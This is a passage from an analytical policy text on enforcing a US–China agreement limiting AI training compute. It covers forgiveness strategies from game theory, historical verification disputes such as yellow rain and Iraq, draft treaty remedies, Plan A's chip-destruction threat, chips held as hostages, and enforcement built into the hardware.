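g = min{1 − (T − C) / (C − S), (C − R) / (T − R)}.

The two terms limit how much a state can forgive before its rival gains by cheating. A state that cheats once gains T − C, then loses C − S if its rival retaliates, which happens with probability 1 − g. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it gains 2 and risks losing 3, so it comes out ahead on average if its rival forgives more than one defection in three. The second limit concerns a state that always cheats. It gets T when its rival forgives and R otherwise, so it does better than by cooperating if g is above one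 half. The lower limit applies, so generous Tit for Tat forgives one defection in three.

After a false alarm, the wronged state then has a one-in-three chance of not retaliating, and each later retaliation has the same chance of being the last. On average, a false alarm leads to two defections instead of an open-ended series.

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund tested generosity in a computer simulation in which 100 strategies competed and occasionally made mistakes (*Nature*, 1992). Strategies that nearly always defected were the first to spread. One close to Tit for Tat then displaced them, and finally a generous strategy that forgave about a third of defections took over. That success may depend on the set-up, because Júnior, da Silva and Wardil (2014), in *Reactive Strategies*, found that defection wins unless the number of available strategies is not too large, in which case generosity does.

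A president is unlikely to decide at random whether to forgive a violation, but could respond only to two violations in a row, a strategy called Tit for Two Tats. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* calls it more forgiving than Tit for Tat but still resistant to exploitation. However, a rival that knows the rule can cheat in every other period and never face retaliation. With the payoffs above, the rival would average 4 instead of 3. Another strategy, which *The Condition for Generous Trust* calls Forgiver, retaliates promptly and then stops, whatever the other side does next. That may suit governments better, because it lets them respond visibly without committing to a long dispute.

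### What forgiveness costs

Molander's formula assumes that each side notices every defection. If inspectors catch a violation with probability q, the probability of retaliation is q × (1 − g), which must still be at least two-thirds. At a detection rate of 90%, the other side can forgive only about one detected violation in four. At 67%, it can forgive none, because about a third of violations already go undetected and unpunished, which is the most the formula allows.

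A forgiving government may also find that its rival commits many small violations, each too minor or too doubtful to be worth a crisis. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that American governments habitually invite this by hesitating to act on violations because they want to protect the arms control process. It says this hesitation may prolong an agreement but can damage US security.

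That criticism is strongest when the violation is clear, as with the Krasnoyarsk radar. When the evidence is doubtful, a government that refuses to forgive may end an agreement that the other side was keeping. The government usually has to decide before it knows whether the other side cheated.

Whether a violation can be forgiven also depends on its size. In Axelrod's game, a player who forgives one defection loses a few points and plays on. An AI agreement could similarly survive an undeclared server room or a late report. A completed forbidden training run is different because the cheating state would keep the model and might need only one. The states could agree in advance to forgive only small violations, but a cheating government could then split a large run among companies so that each company's share looked small.

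### Yellow rain

On September 13, 1981, Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced in West Berlin that the United States had physical evidence that poisons made from mold were being used in Southeast Asia. The United States accused the Soviet Union of supplying them to its allies in Laos and Vietnam, and of using toxins in Afghanistan. If the accusations were true, these acts violated both the Biological Weapons Convention and the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war.

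Refugees from Laos, many of them Hmong, had described a yellow substance falling from aircraft, followed by illness and death. Haig's physical evidence was a single leaf and stem sample from Cambodia in which a laboratory had reported finding the toxins. UN experts investigated, but the governments concerned would not let them into the areas of the alleged attacks. In 1982 the experts reported that they could neither prove the allegations nor disregard the circumstantial evidence.

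Other scientists examined the yellow spots and found they were full of pollen. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues proposed that the spots were the droppings of wild honeybees. In 1984 Meselson and the bee researcher Thomas Seeley went to Thailand and watched swarms release showers of droppings. British and American military laboratories tested dozens of samples without finding the toxins. Most scientists who have studied the case now accept the bee explanation, though some researchers still think attacks of some kind took place. The US government has never withdrawn the accusation.

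The false alarm, if it was one, did little damage to the Biological Weapons Convention because the United States didn't want biological weapons and so didn't defect in turn. But the Reagan administration cited yellow rain when it argued for producing new chemical weapons, which no treaty then prohibited. If the convention had limited something the Pentagon wanted to build, the accusation could have given the Pentagon a reason to start building it.

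Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was breaking the same convention at Biopreparat, although the specific violation American officials alleged had probably not happened. The 1979 outbreak at Sverdlovsk had given them good reason to suspect the Soviets, which may have made the yellow rain story easier to believe. Critics of the accusation also misjudged Soviet behavior. Meselson at first found the Soviet account of Sverdlovsk plausible, but later led the team that disproved it.

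### What would doubtful evidence look like in AI?

Missing chips would probably cause disputes. Chips break, companies resell them, and clerks make mistakes. If a country has ten million advanced chips and its register is 99.9% accurate, inspectors may fail to find 10,000 of them, which is enough for two runs of the size in the first section's example. The gap could come from careless bookkeeping, a smuggling ring or a secret government cluster.

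Inspectors may find it hard to judge what a chip is doing even when they can see it. Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that classifying chips' activity is very difficult, even with substantial data about their use and no attempt at concealment. A company might run several experiments, each below the compute limit, and inspectors might suspect that they are parts of one larger run. The two sides could then disagree in good faith about how to add them up.

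The problem is common to technologies with both civilian and military uses, which *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) identifies as difficult for arms control. A missile silo is easy to recognize, but a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places AI data centers between the two. They are large and conspicuous, but the same cluster can serve researchers, paying customers, intelligence analysts and the military.

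A refused inspection proves little if honest states often refuse too, even though it may look like an admission. Suppose 90% of cheating states and 30% of honest ones would turn inspectors away from a military data center. If the inspectors initially put the chance of cheating at 5%, a refusal should raise it to only about 14%.

### Why an honest state might refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman explain such refusals with a "transparency–security trade-off." They model a state that might arm in secret and a rival that monitors it. The rival needs enough access to catch cheating, but inspections can also show it where the other state's forces are weak. With too much access, the rival would gain more from using that knowledge in a war or an arms race than from keeping the agreement. If deterring cheating requires more access than is safe to give, the two states can't make a deal.

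In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states can always reach a deal if inspections reveal nothing of military value beyond whether each side is complying, however strong the temptation to cheat. Enough monitoring would also free them from the security dilemma, since neither would have to guess the other's intentions. Coe and Vaynman therefore conclude that arms control is rare because of what else inspectors might learn. They find evidence of this trade-off between monitoring and security in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

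Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that protected him. Inspectors had good reason to want access, because the palaces were large enough to hide weapons work and the office had concealed the earlier programs. But the CIA had penetrated inspection teams, and the United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow Saddam.

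Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons. The 2002 intelligence assessment rested almost entirely on presumption. The lack of direct evidence did not surprise analysts, because Iraq had been so good at concealment. By that reasoning, Iraq could hardly have cleared itself without granting the kind of access that Saddam thought might get him killed. The mistake contributed to the American invasion in 2003.

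Between the wars, Britain resisted inspections of its army and air force for milder reasons. Its ministers feared that inspectors would discover how few weapons Britain had, and that France would then stop trusting British promises to defend France. An AI laboratory might also want to hide that its chips were unreliable or its research was behind schedule, even if it had kept to every limit.

The two superpowers worked around this problem in the INF Treaty. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories, so the negotiators settled for less access. At one missile plant, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the others. Harack and colleagues want to do something similar with software. Both sides would build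 and check a data center where programs could examine one side's confidential records and report only whether it had complied. They think a few years of serious work could make rules for data centers verifiable, but this depends on security that nobody has yet demonstrated against a determined government.

### Could better detection make agreement harder?

Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, is more worried about what better monitoring would reveal. In an August 2026 article in *War on the Rocks*, an online magazine on military affairs, he considers an agreement that would require the United States and China to declare training runs above a certain size and let monitors check them.

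The AI tools that detect an undeclared run could also extract other information from the same records. A series of harmless-looking totals might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and outage records might show how reliable a country's computing supply is. A government must also consider what future AI systems could learn from data its rival has stored.

Daley expects this to start a cycle. Governments that fear spying release less data, which leaves more doubt about whether they are complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement then use that doubt to argue for stricter proof. Stricter proof requires more access, which increases the fear of spying. Daley concludes that a "technically stronger monitor can therefore narrow the space for agreement."

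His main example is the nuclear test ban talks of 1963. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have had to visit the site. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. These numbers reflected how much doubt each government was willing to accept and did not come from seismologists. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

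Opponents of a full test ban also pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was physically possible, but it was unclear how easily anyone could do it without leaving other traces. Opponents assumed the case easiest for a cheater and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as a reason to reject the ban. Daley expects similar arguments over AI, in which opponents present every imaginable way of hiding a training run as proof that nobody can verify the agreement.

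Daley suggests two ways to slow the cycle. Monitoring systems should separate evidence of compliance from other secrets and let the inspected state check what they collected and passed on. Experts whom both sides trust should also test proposed methods of cheating in advance and publish how uncertain their findings are. He doesn't claim that either would end the political argument.

The history of satellites suggests the opposite. Coe and Vaynman argue that better satellite surveillance allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to conclude SALT I after similar talks had failed in 1964. But satellites did not require either side to let the other into its bases. A limit on training compute would probably need sensors or software inside data centers, so Daley's warning is more relevant there. That warning is based on earlier arms control, though, and nobody has tested it on a working AI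 agreement.

### How sure must a Verifier be?

Harack and colleagues treat the required level of certainty as a political choice and set no general threshold. They give the example of a system that works perfectly but covers only 80% of a Prover's computing hardware. Whether the other 20% matters depends on the purpose of the agreement. If the country had ten million chips, the uncovered share would be two million, enough for more than 500 simultaneous runs of the size in the first section's example. That might be acceptable if the aim was to learn about a rival's general direction, but not if a single forbidden run could be decisive.

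A state can show that it has a capability much more easily than it can show that it has no secret team or cluster. Inspectors can reduce the doubt by accounting for as many chips as possible, which leaves fewer for hidden work, but a secret chip factory would make their count incomplete. No past agreement has been perfectly verifiable, as US Secretary of State George Shultz said when he defended the INF Treaty in 1988.

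States that expect deception may insist on more verification. Vaynman argues in her 2026 book that political upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible. Rivals that had relied on informal understandings then tend to choose light monitoring, while those that had expected deception risk an agreement with intensive verification. The United States and China would more likely be among those that had expected deception.

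A verifier can raise its certainty by combining tools, as Harack and colleagues recommend, but the result depends on how it combines them. Suppose it has three tools, such as power meters, network taps and chip records. Each catches 90% of cheats and wrongly flags 5% of honest states. Assume their errors are independent and, as before, that 5% of states cheat. The last column assumes quarterly reviews and an agreement that ends at the first alarm.

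| Rule for raising an alarm | Cheats caught | Honest states flagged | Chance a flagged state is guilty | Chance an honest pair keeps its agreement for five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tool only | 90% | 5% | 49% | 36% |
| Any of the three | 99.9% | 14.3% | 27% | 5% |
| At least two of the three | 97.2% | 0.7% | 88% | 86% |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.01% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

A government afraid of missing anything would act on any one of the three tools, and would have a 95% chance of wrecking an honest agreement within five years. In every column, waiting for two tools to agree is better than relying on one. With Axelrod's or Gan's payoffs, an 88% probability of guilt would also justify a response.

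Real tools are unlikely to fail independently. An unusual but legal program might raise both a data center's power use and its network traffic, so two alarms could have the same innocent cause. A skilled cheat would try to fool all the tools at once. The Verifier must also wait for the second result, which uses up part of the response window.

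## What could a state do short of leaving the agreement?

While a Verifier waits for a second result, it can ask the other side to explain the first one, demand to see the site, or insist that some chips stay off until it has an answer. Baker and colleagues list five such steps, from least to most burdensome: requesting clarification, investigating a particular point, demanding more intrusive checks, demanding a temporary pause of a computing cluster, and imposing partial penalties. A government can go further by matching the violation, cutting off benefits, demanding hardware, organizing sanctions, or giving notice that it will leave.

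These steps matter most for small violations. Nobody would believe a threat to restart an AI race over an undeclared server room, so a government with no milder response would probably leave that violation and later ones unpunished.

### Who acts, how fast, and whether the accused can stop it

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has unusually detailed procedures. An Executive Council governs it. The Council's only initial members are the United States and China, and it can act only by consensus. A technical body does the daily work, but either Council member can veto its decisions. The table assumes that one of these two powers accuses the other, and it follows the draft's rules where they exist.

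| Response | Who acts | How fast | Can the accused stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for an explanation | The wronged state | Answer due in five days | No, but it can answer evasively |
| Challenge inspection | The Council | Access within 24 hours of the Council's decision | Yes |
| Extra monitoring | The Council | No deadline | Yes |
| Matching the violation in size | The wronged state | A month or more for a large run | No |
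| Suspending benefits or chip supply | The states that provide them | At once, though old chips keep working | No |
| Surrender of hardware | The Council orders it and the violator hands it over | No deadline | Yes |
| Coordinated sanctions | The Council calls for them and each government decides | Weeks to years | It can block the call but not the sanctions |
| Withdrawal | The wronged state | 12 months' notice | No |

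A challenge inspection is a visit to a suspected site at short notice. Under the draft, the accused must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the Council then calls an inspection, the accused has 24 hours to open the site. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Inspectors could be inside about a week after the first complaint, while a 30-day training run was still going.

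Inspectors would get in only if the accused state agreed, because it has a vote on the Council and must also approve the inspectors. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the draft takes as its model, a challenge inspection instead goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council vote against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused votes. On a council of two, excluding both would leave nobody to vote. A right to inspect may also go unused. No member asked for a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

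Another rule in the draft, also subject to the veto, works better when the evidence is doubtful. If the technical body can't get enough assurance about what some chips are doing, their owner must power them off, and inspectors check that they stay off. Nobody has to prove a violation first. If this turns out to be a mistake, the owner loses a few weeks of computing, which is far easier to put right than a retaliatory training run.

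The draft allows mid-sized training runs only with written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Either side may withhold approval, and the accused state can't veto that refusal. The rule is meant as a safety check, but a wronged state could also use it as a penalty by refusing to approve the violator's lawful runs until it got an answer. The violator would probably refuse in return, and mid-sized training would stop in both countries. This retaliation is unusually safe because each step reduces AI development, but it would have little effect on a government whose forbidden run was nearly finished somewhere else.

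The mildest way to defect in turn is to match the size of the violation. If China trained a model with three times the permitted compute, the United States would train one of the same size and then return to the limit. Negotiators could write this into the agreement. Finke discusses limits that rise in stages as certain conditions are met, and a proven violation could be one of those conditions, raising the limit for both sides to the level the violator had reached. The Second London Naval Treaty had a similar clause. Britain, France and the United States used it in 1938 to raise their limit on battleships from 35,000 to 45,000 tons, because Japan, which hadn't signed, would not say how large its new ships were.

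A rule like this keeps inspectors in place and makes clear how far the response will go. But the violator gets the higher limit it wanted, and if the forbidden model is dangerous, the response creates a second dangerous model.

A state could suspend a violator's benefits, as under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members can lose access to peaceful nuclear technology if they break it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests revoking the licenses that chips need to run, or restricting trade. In an online post about the draft agreement published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), MIRI's Technical Governance Team proposes giving members access to shared computing clusters, which they could presumably lose. The threat of losing access could work well against a country with few chips of its own, but the United States wouldn't need it, and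 China already does without the best American chips.

### The draft lets either power block an inspection but not an air strike

Article XI, the draft's article on disputes, gives the Council four remedies for a violation. The Council can require extra monitoring or restrictions, require the violator to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions". If the violator is the United States or China, it can veto all four.

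Under Article XII, any party may take Protective Actions on its own, without a vote, if it has credible evidence that a state is working toward superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chip clusters, and military strikes on AI hardware. Force should be a last resort, and except in emergencies it should come after trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The attacker must publish what it is targeting and when it will stop, and it may not use the action to take territory or change a regime. The other parties promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression or retaliate against it.

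The Council reviews each action afterwards and can apply its Article XI remedies to an attacker that went too far. Under the same consensus rule, however, the United States or China could veto a finding against itself.

Scher and colleagues spell this out because they regard deterrence as central to the agreement and think explicit threats deter better. They set deadlines in hours and days so that parties will wait for a ruling before using force. But a government has little reason to wait for a ruling that the accused can veto, so the rules may push a crisis between the two main powers toward force sooner than intended. A nuclear power is also unlikely to keep its promise not to retaliate while its data centers are under attack. Article XII is more useful when the United States and China are acting together against a smaller country.

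The remedies in the MIRI Technical Governance Team's draft do not include defecting in turn. This makes sense, because the team expects superintelligence to kill everyone no matter who builds it. Still, the team concedes that countries with their own chips might abandon the agreement and join the race if they weren't certain of stopping a forbidden project.

### Leaving with notice

The draft allows a state to withdraw on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. During that year, the state must either move all its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment abroad to someone the Council approves, or make them permanently unusable. Afterwards, other parties may still attack it if it works toward superintelligence.

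These terms apply equally to a cheat and its victim. If China broke the agreement and the United States gave notice in response, the United States would have to give up its own chips. No American government would do that. The United States would more likely suspend the agreement under general treaty law and keep all its chips.

Finke proposes much easier terms. The limits would last for a fixed period, during which a new organization would work out when to relax them. A state could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. He has in mind a country outside the agreement that suddenly acquires enough chips to compete and needs about four months to build a data center for them. The notice period is short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements that two political scientists analyzed. Finke also argues that states are more likely to violate an agreement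 that leaves them too little sovereignty. An easy exit may therefore prevent some secret cheating, since a government that wants to leave can do so openly.

Even four months' notice is slow when the cheating state already has its chips. A wronged state that had to give that much notice before racing would have to subtract it from its response window, and the agreement in Gan's main example could then last only until about month 4. If the notice period were 12 months, the agreement could never begin, because the whole window is only 12 months at the start. A notice period should bind a state that leaves for its own reasons but not one that is responding to a violation, though the two governments may disagree about which case applies.

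### Plan A and the destruction of chips

Plan A, released on July 9 (Axios, *First look*, 2026), would have the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Each country would keep nearly all its chips at sites the other could audit. According to Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Introducing Plan A*, the United States could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were at such sites, and China could be equally confident about American chips.

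A threat to restart the race would be especially dangerous under Plan A. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by the research group Forethought, warns that chips would keep accumulating during the slowdown, so if the deal collapsed, the race would be much faster than if nobody had tried to slow down. Dangerous methods would accumulate as well. The paper explains that companies would have to publish their new algorithms, and an international consortium would decide which ones to ban. A defector could apply all the banned ones almost at once.

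The plan therefore relies on a different threat, mutually assured compute destruction. Each side could destroy the other's chips but would lose its own. This threat has an advantage over defecting in turn, because a government afraid of a race could carry it out without joining one.

Whether a wronged state would destroy all the chips depends on how much it needs its own. With Gan's payoffs, survival is worth 1, and a state that waits while its rival breaks out gets 0.6. Suppose that destroying all the chips removes the danger from AI along with the benefits. The wronged state then gets 1 minus the value of its own chips, so it prefers destruction to waiting only if that value is below 0.4. The value might be that low in the first year. But in the world of Plan A, only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*,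 so destroying the chips would shut down most of the economy. By then the threat, like a nuclear one, would be believable against an imminent takeover but hardly anything else.

Hidden chips would also survive. If China had ten million chips and 1.5% of them were outside the audited sites, those 150,000 chips would be enough for 39 simultaneous runs of the size in the first section's example. That is a small advantage while both countries have millions of chips, but once both had lost their declared chips, China would have most of the advanced computing left in the two countries.

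The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A offers almost no procedure for settling disputes short of this destruction. In the plan's scenario for 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. American regulators want to ban it, Chinese regulators don't, and the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban that binds both countries. The essay contrasts this with the World Trade Organization, whose procedures are supposed to produce different outcomes than raw power would. A member of the Plan A team replies that the team debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design, but that transparency plus the threat of destruction already improves on the present.

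Two further objections from the same exchange are harder to answer. If one country's economy depended less on chips than the other's, it could gain by triggering the destruction, with or without a violation. Nuclear deterrence also has a clear signal, because radar can detect a launch, but here the signal might come from a panel of experts who often disagree.

A partial version, in which each side could switch the other's clusters off and on one at a time, would meet some of these objections. A state could then match its response to the violation, and the other side could recover from a false alarm. This would also provide a way to enforce the temporary pauses that Baker and colleagues suggest a Verifier could demand.

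### Chips as hostages

Plan A makes each country's chips a hostage for its good behavior. Economists use "hostage" to mean something valuable that one party to a deal puts within the other's reach, so that the first party can lose it for breaking the deal without a court having to act. Oliver Williamson analyzed the practice among companies in 1983. Scher and colleagues mention three ways to apply the idea to AI: switches that let each side permanently shut off the other's clusters, chips that stop working unless several governments keep approving them, and data centers in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy the hardware. They left all three out of their draft because they wanted it to include only minimal methods.

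Adding a hostage worth H to Gan's example lowers the detection probability needed to deter cheating from 0.7 / 2.2 to 0.7 / (2.2 + H), because a state caught cheating in time loses the hostage as well as its lead. If the wronged state is too frightened to race, the cheating state keeps its breakout and loses only the hostage, so the probability needed is 0.7 / H.

| Value of the hostage (H) | Detection needed if the wronged state would race | Detection needed if it would do nothing |
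|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | No rate is enough |
| 0.5 | 26% | No rate is enough |
| 1 | 22% | 70% |
| 2 | 17% | 35% |

The last column is more important because it shows that a large enough hostage deters cheating even when nobody believes the threat to race. No other penalty in this section does that without force. But the hostage has to be very large, and a few spare server halls in Switzerland would not be enough. At the start of Gan's pause, the most monitoring the two states would accept gives a 49% chance of timely detection, so H would have to be at least 1.4, more than a third of the value he puts on sole control of the most advanced AI.

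Williamson saw that the holder of a hostage has a reason to allege a violation if it would profit by keeping the hostage. A good hostage is therefore worth a lot to the state that posts it and little to anyone else, and chips fail that test because every government wants them. Negotiators could avoid this by having forfeited chips destroyed or locked, so that the accuser gains no hardware. The accuser might still welcome its rival's loss, which is the problem of unequal dependence again.

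Keeping the hostage chips in a joint data center in a neutral country could reduce the burden on their owner, which could keep using them remotely until it cheated. Chinese companies already rent many chips abroad, and those chips would have been available as a hostage if Washington had not begun to restrict such rentals.

The United States and Iran made a similar arrangement with money. Under the 1981 settlement that freed the American diplomats held in Tehran, $1 billion of Iran's frozen assets went into an account in the Netherlands, and a tribunal in The Hague could pay American claims from it without asking Iran again. Iran promised to top up the account whenever it fell below $500 million, but stopped doing so in the 1990s. The tribunal could enforce its awards as long as there was money in the account, but the promise to refill it was as hard to enforce as any other promise by a state.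 Chips held as a hostage have the same weakness, because they lose value as they go out of date within a few years, and the state would have to keep supplying new ones.

### Rules built into the chips

A chip can also enforce a limit directly by blocking forbidden computations. Aarne and Petrie compare an agreement enforced this way with one in which the same security processors only report what the chips are doing.

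When the chips only report, both states can leave at once. When the rules are built into the chips, all or most of the parties must sign an update with their cryptographic keys to change them. A state that wants to leave has to make new chips without the restrictions, which takes time and gives the others a chance to react. This prevents the sudden collapse into a race that Forethought worries about.

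The danger is that a state could secretly unlock its own chips while its rival's stay locked. It could also refuse to sign the update that would unlock its rival's chips, and so hold everyone else to rules it no longer follows. In Aarne and Petrie's stability model, cheating is worthwhile when the cheat's chance of winning is above 74%. Suppose that chance is 60% if the rival can respond at once, and 80% if the rival must first unlock its own chips. The agreement based on reporting would then hold, but the one based on built-in rules would not.

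Aarne and Petrie prefer reporting alone unless a state could gain a decisive advantage within hours of breaking the rules. In that case, even a quick response would come too late, and only built-in limits would help. They did not consider this scenario very plausible in 2025.

The chance of a secret unlocking depends on the method. A state might corrupt chips at the factory, and Aarne and Petrie suggest examining one finished device in a thousand. If a forbidden run needed 3,800 altered chips, inspectors would have about a 98% chance of picking at least one, though they would still have to recognize the alteration. Two rival blocs could also each supply a security processor for every chip, and the chip would lock if their outputs differed. Neither measure would help against a software flaw that unlocked every chip at once.

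A license that expires falls between these two designs. A chip would run only while it held a current license, signed by some group of governments. This would help with the missing chips that are likely to cause disputes. An honest government that had lost 10,000 chips could let the others deny licenses to those chips, and if the mechanism worked, no secret project could use them.

The difficulty is deciding which powers must sign a license. If one major power's signature is enough, the accused can license its own chips and escape the penalty. If every major power must sign, any of them can shut down everyone else's AI industry, in a trade dispute as easily as after a violation. With three blocs and a rule that two must sign, two could jointly deny licenses to the third. Aarne and Petrie think a limited set of computations that every chip would always permit could reduce the harm, but they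 expect it to be hard to build at first.

All these devices work only on the chips they cover. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the compute threshold at which a policy stops working, and point out that enforcement gets harder if dangerous models need less compute over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 3,800 chips today would take about 140 in three years and 16 in five. Their draft lets anyone keep up to 16 chips unmonitored, and they propose to restrict AI research largely because compute needs could fall this far.

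### If a major power takes the chips back

Suppose inspectors prove that China has trained a forbidden model, and the agreement requires it to forfeit the chips in a jointly run data center near Shanghai. Chinese police could escort the foreign staff to the airport. A shutoff switch that needs an outside signal would fail as soon as someone cut the cables. Expiring licenses are harder to defeat because the chips stop by themselves, but China would have the hardware and as much time as it wanted to try to bypass the restrictions. The United States would face the same temptation with a facility in Virginia.

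Moving the facility to a third country would protect it from the violator's police, but the violator's government could still put pressure on the host. The host would have to confiscate property worth many billions of dollars from one of its largest trading partners, perhaps within days, and on evidence that the owner disputed. Few countries would be neutral enough for both powers to trust and strong enough to do this. The most dependable host would be the rival, with Chinese chips held in America and American chips held in China. Each would have a strong reason to carry out the forfeiture. But each could also spy on the chips in its territory, and would be tempted to seize them in any other crisis, such as one over Taiwan.

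A violator may also decide that breaking the agreement is worth losing the assets held hostage. Soon after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. They needed neither a court judgment nor Russian cooperation, and Russia couldn't get the money back, but it kept fighting. A government that expected a forbidden model to decide the balance of power could likewise accept the loss of a data center. The wronged state would then again have to choose between racing, using force and accepting the result.

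Holding a hostage might still help a state detect planned cheating that sensors could miss. Before cheating, a careful government would try to reduce what it stood to lose by bringing its newest chips home, delaying deliveries to the joint facility or letting the deposit run down. The other side could see all of this without inspecting any training runs.
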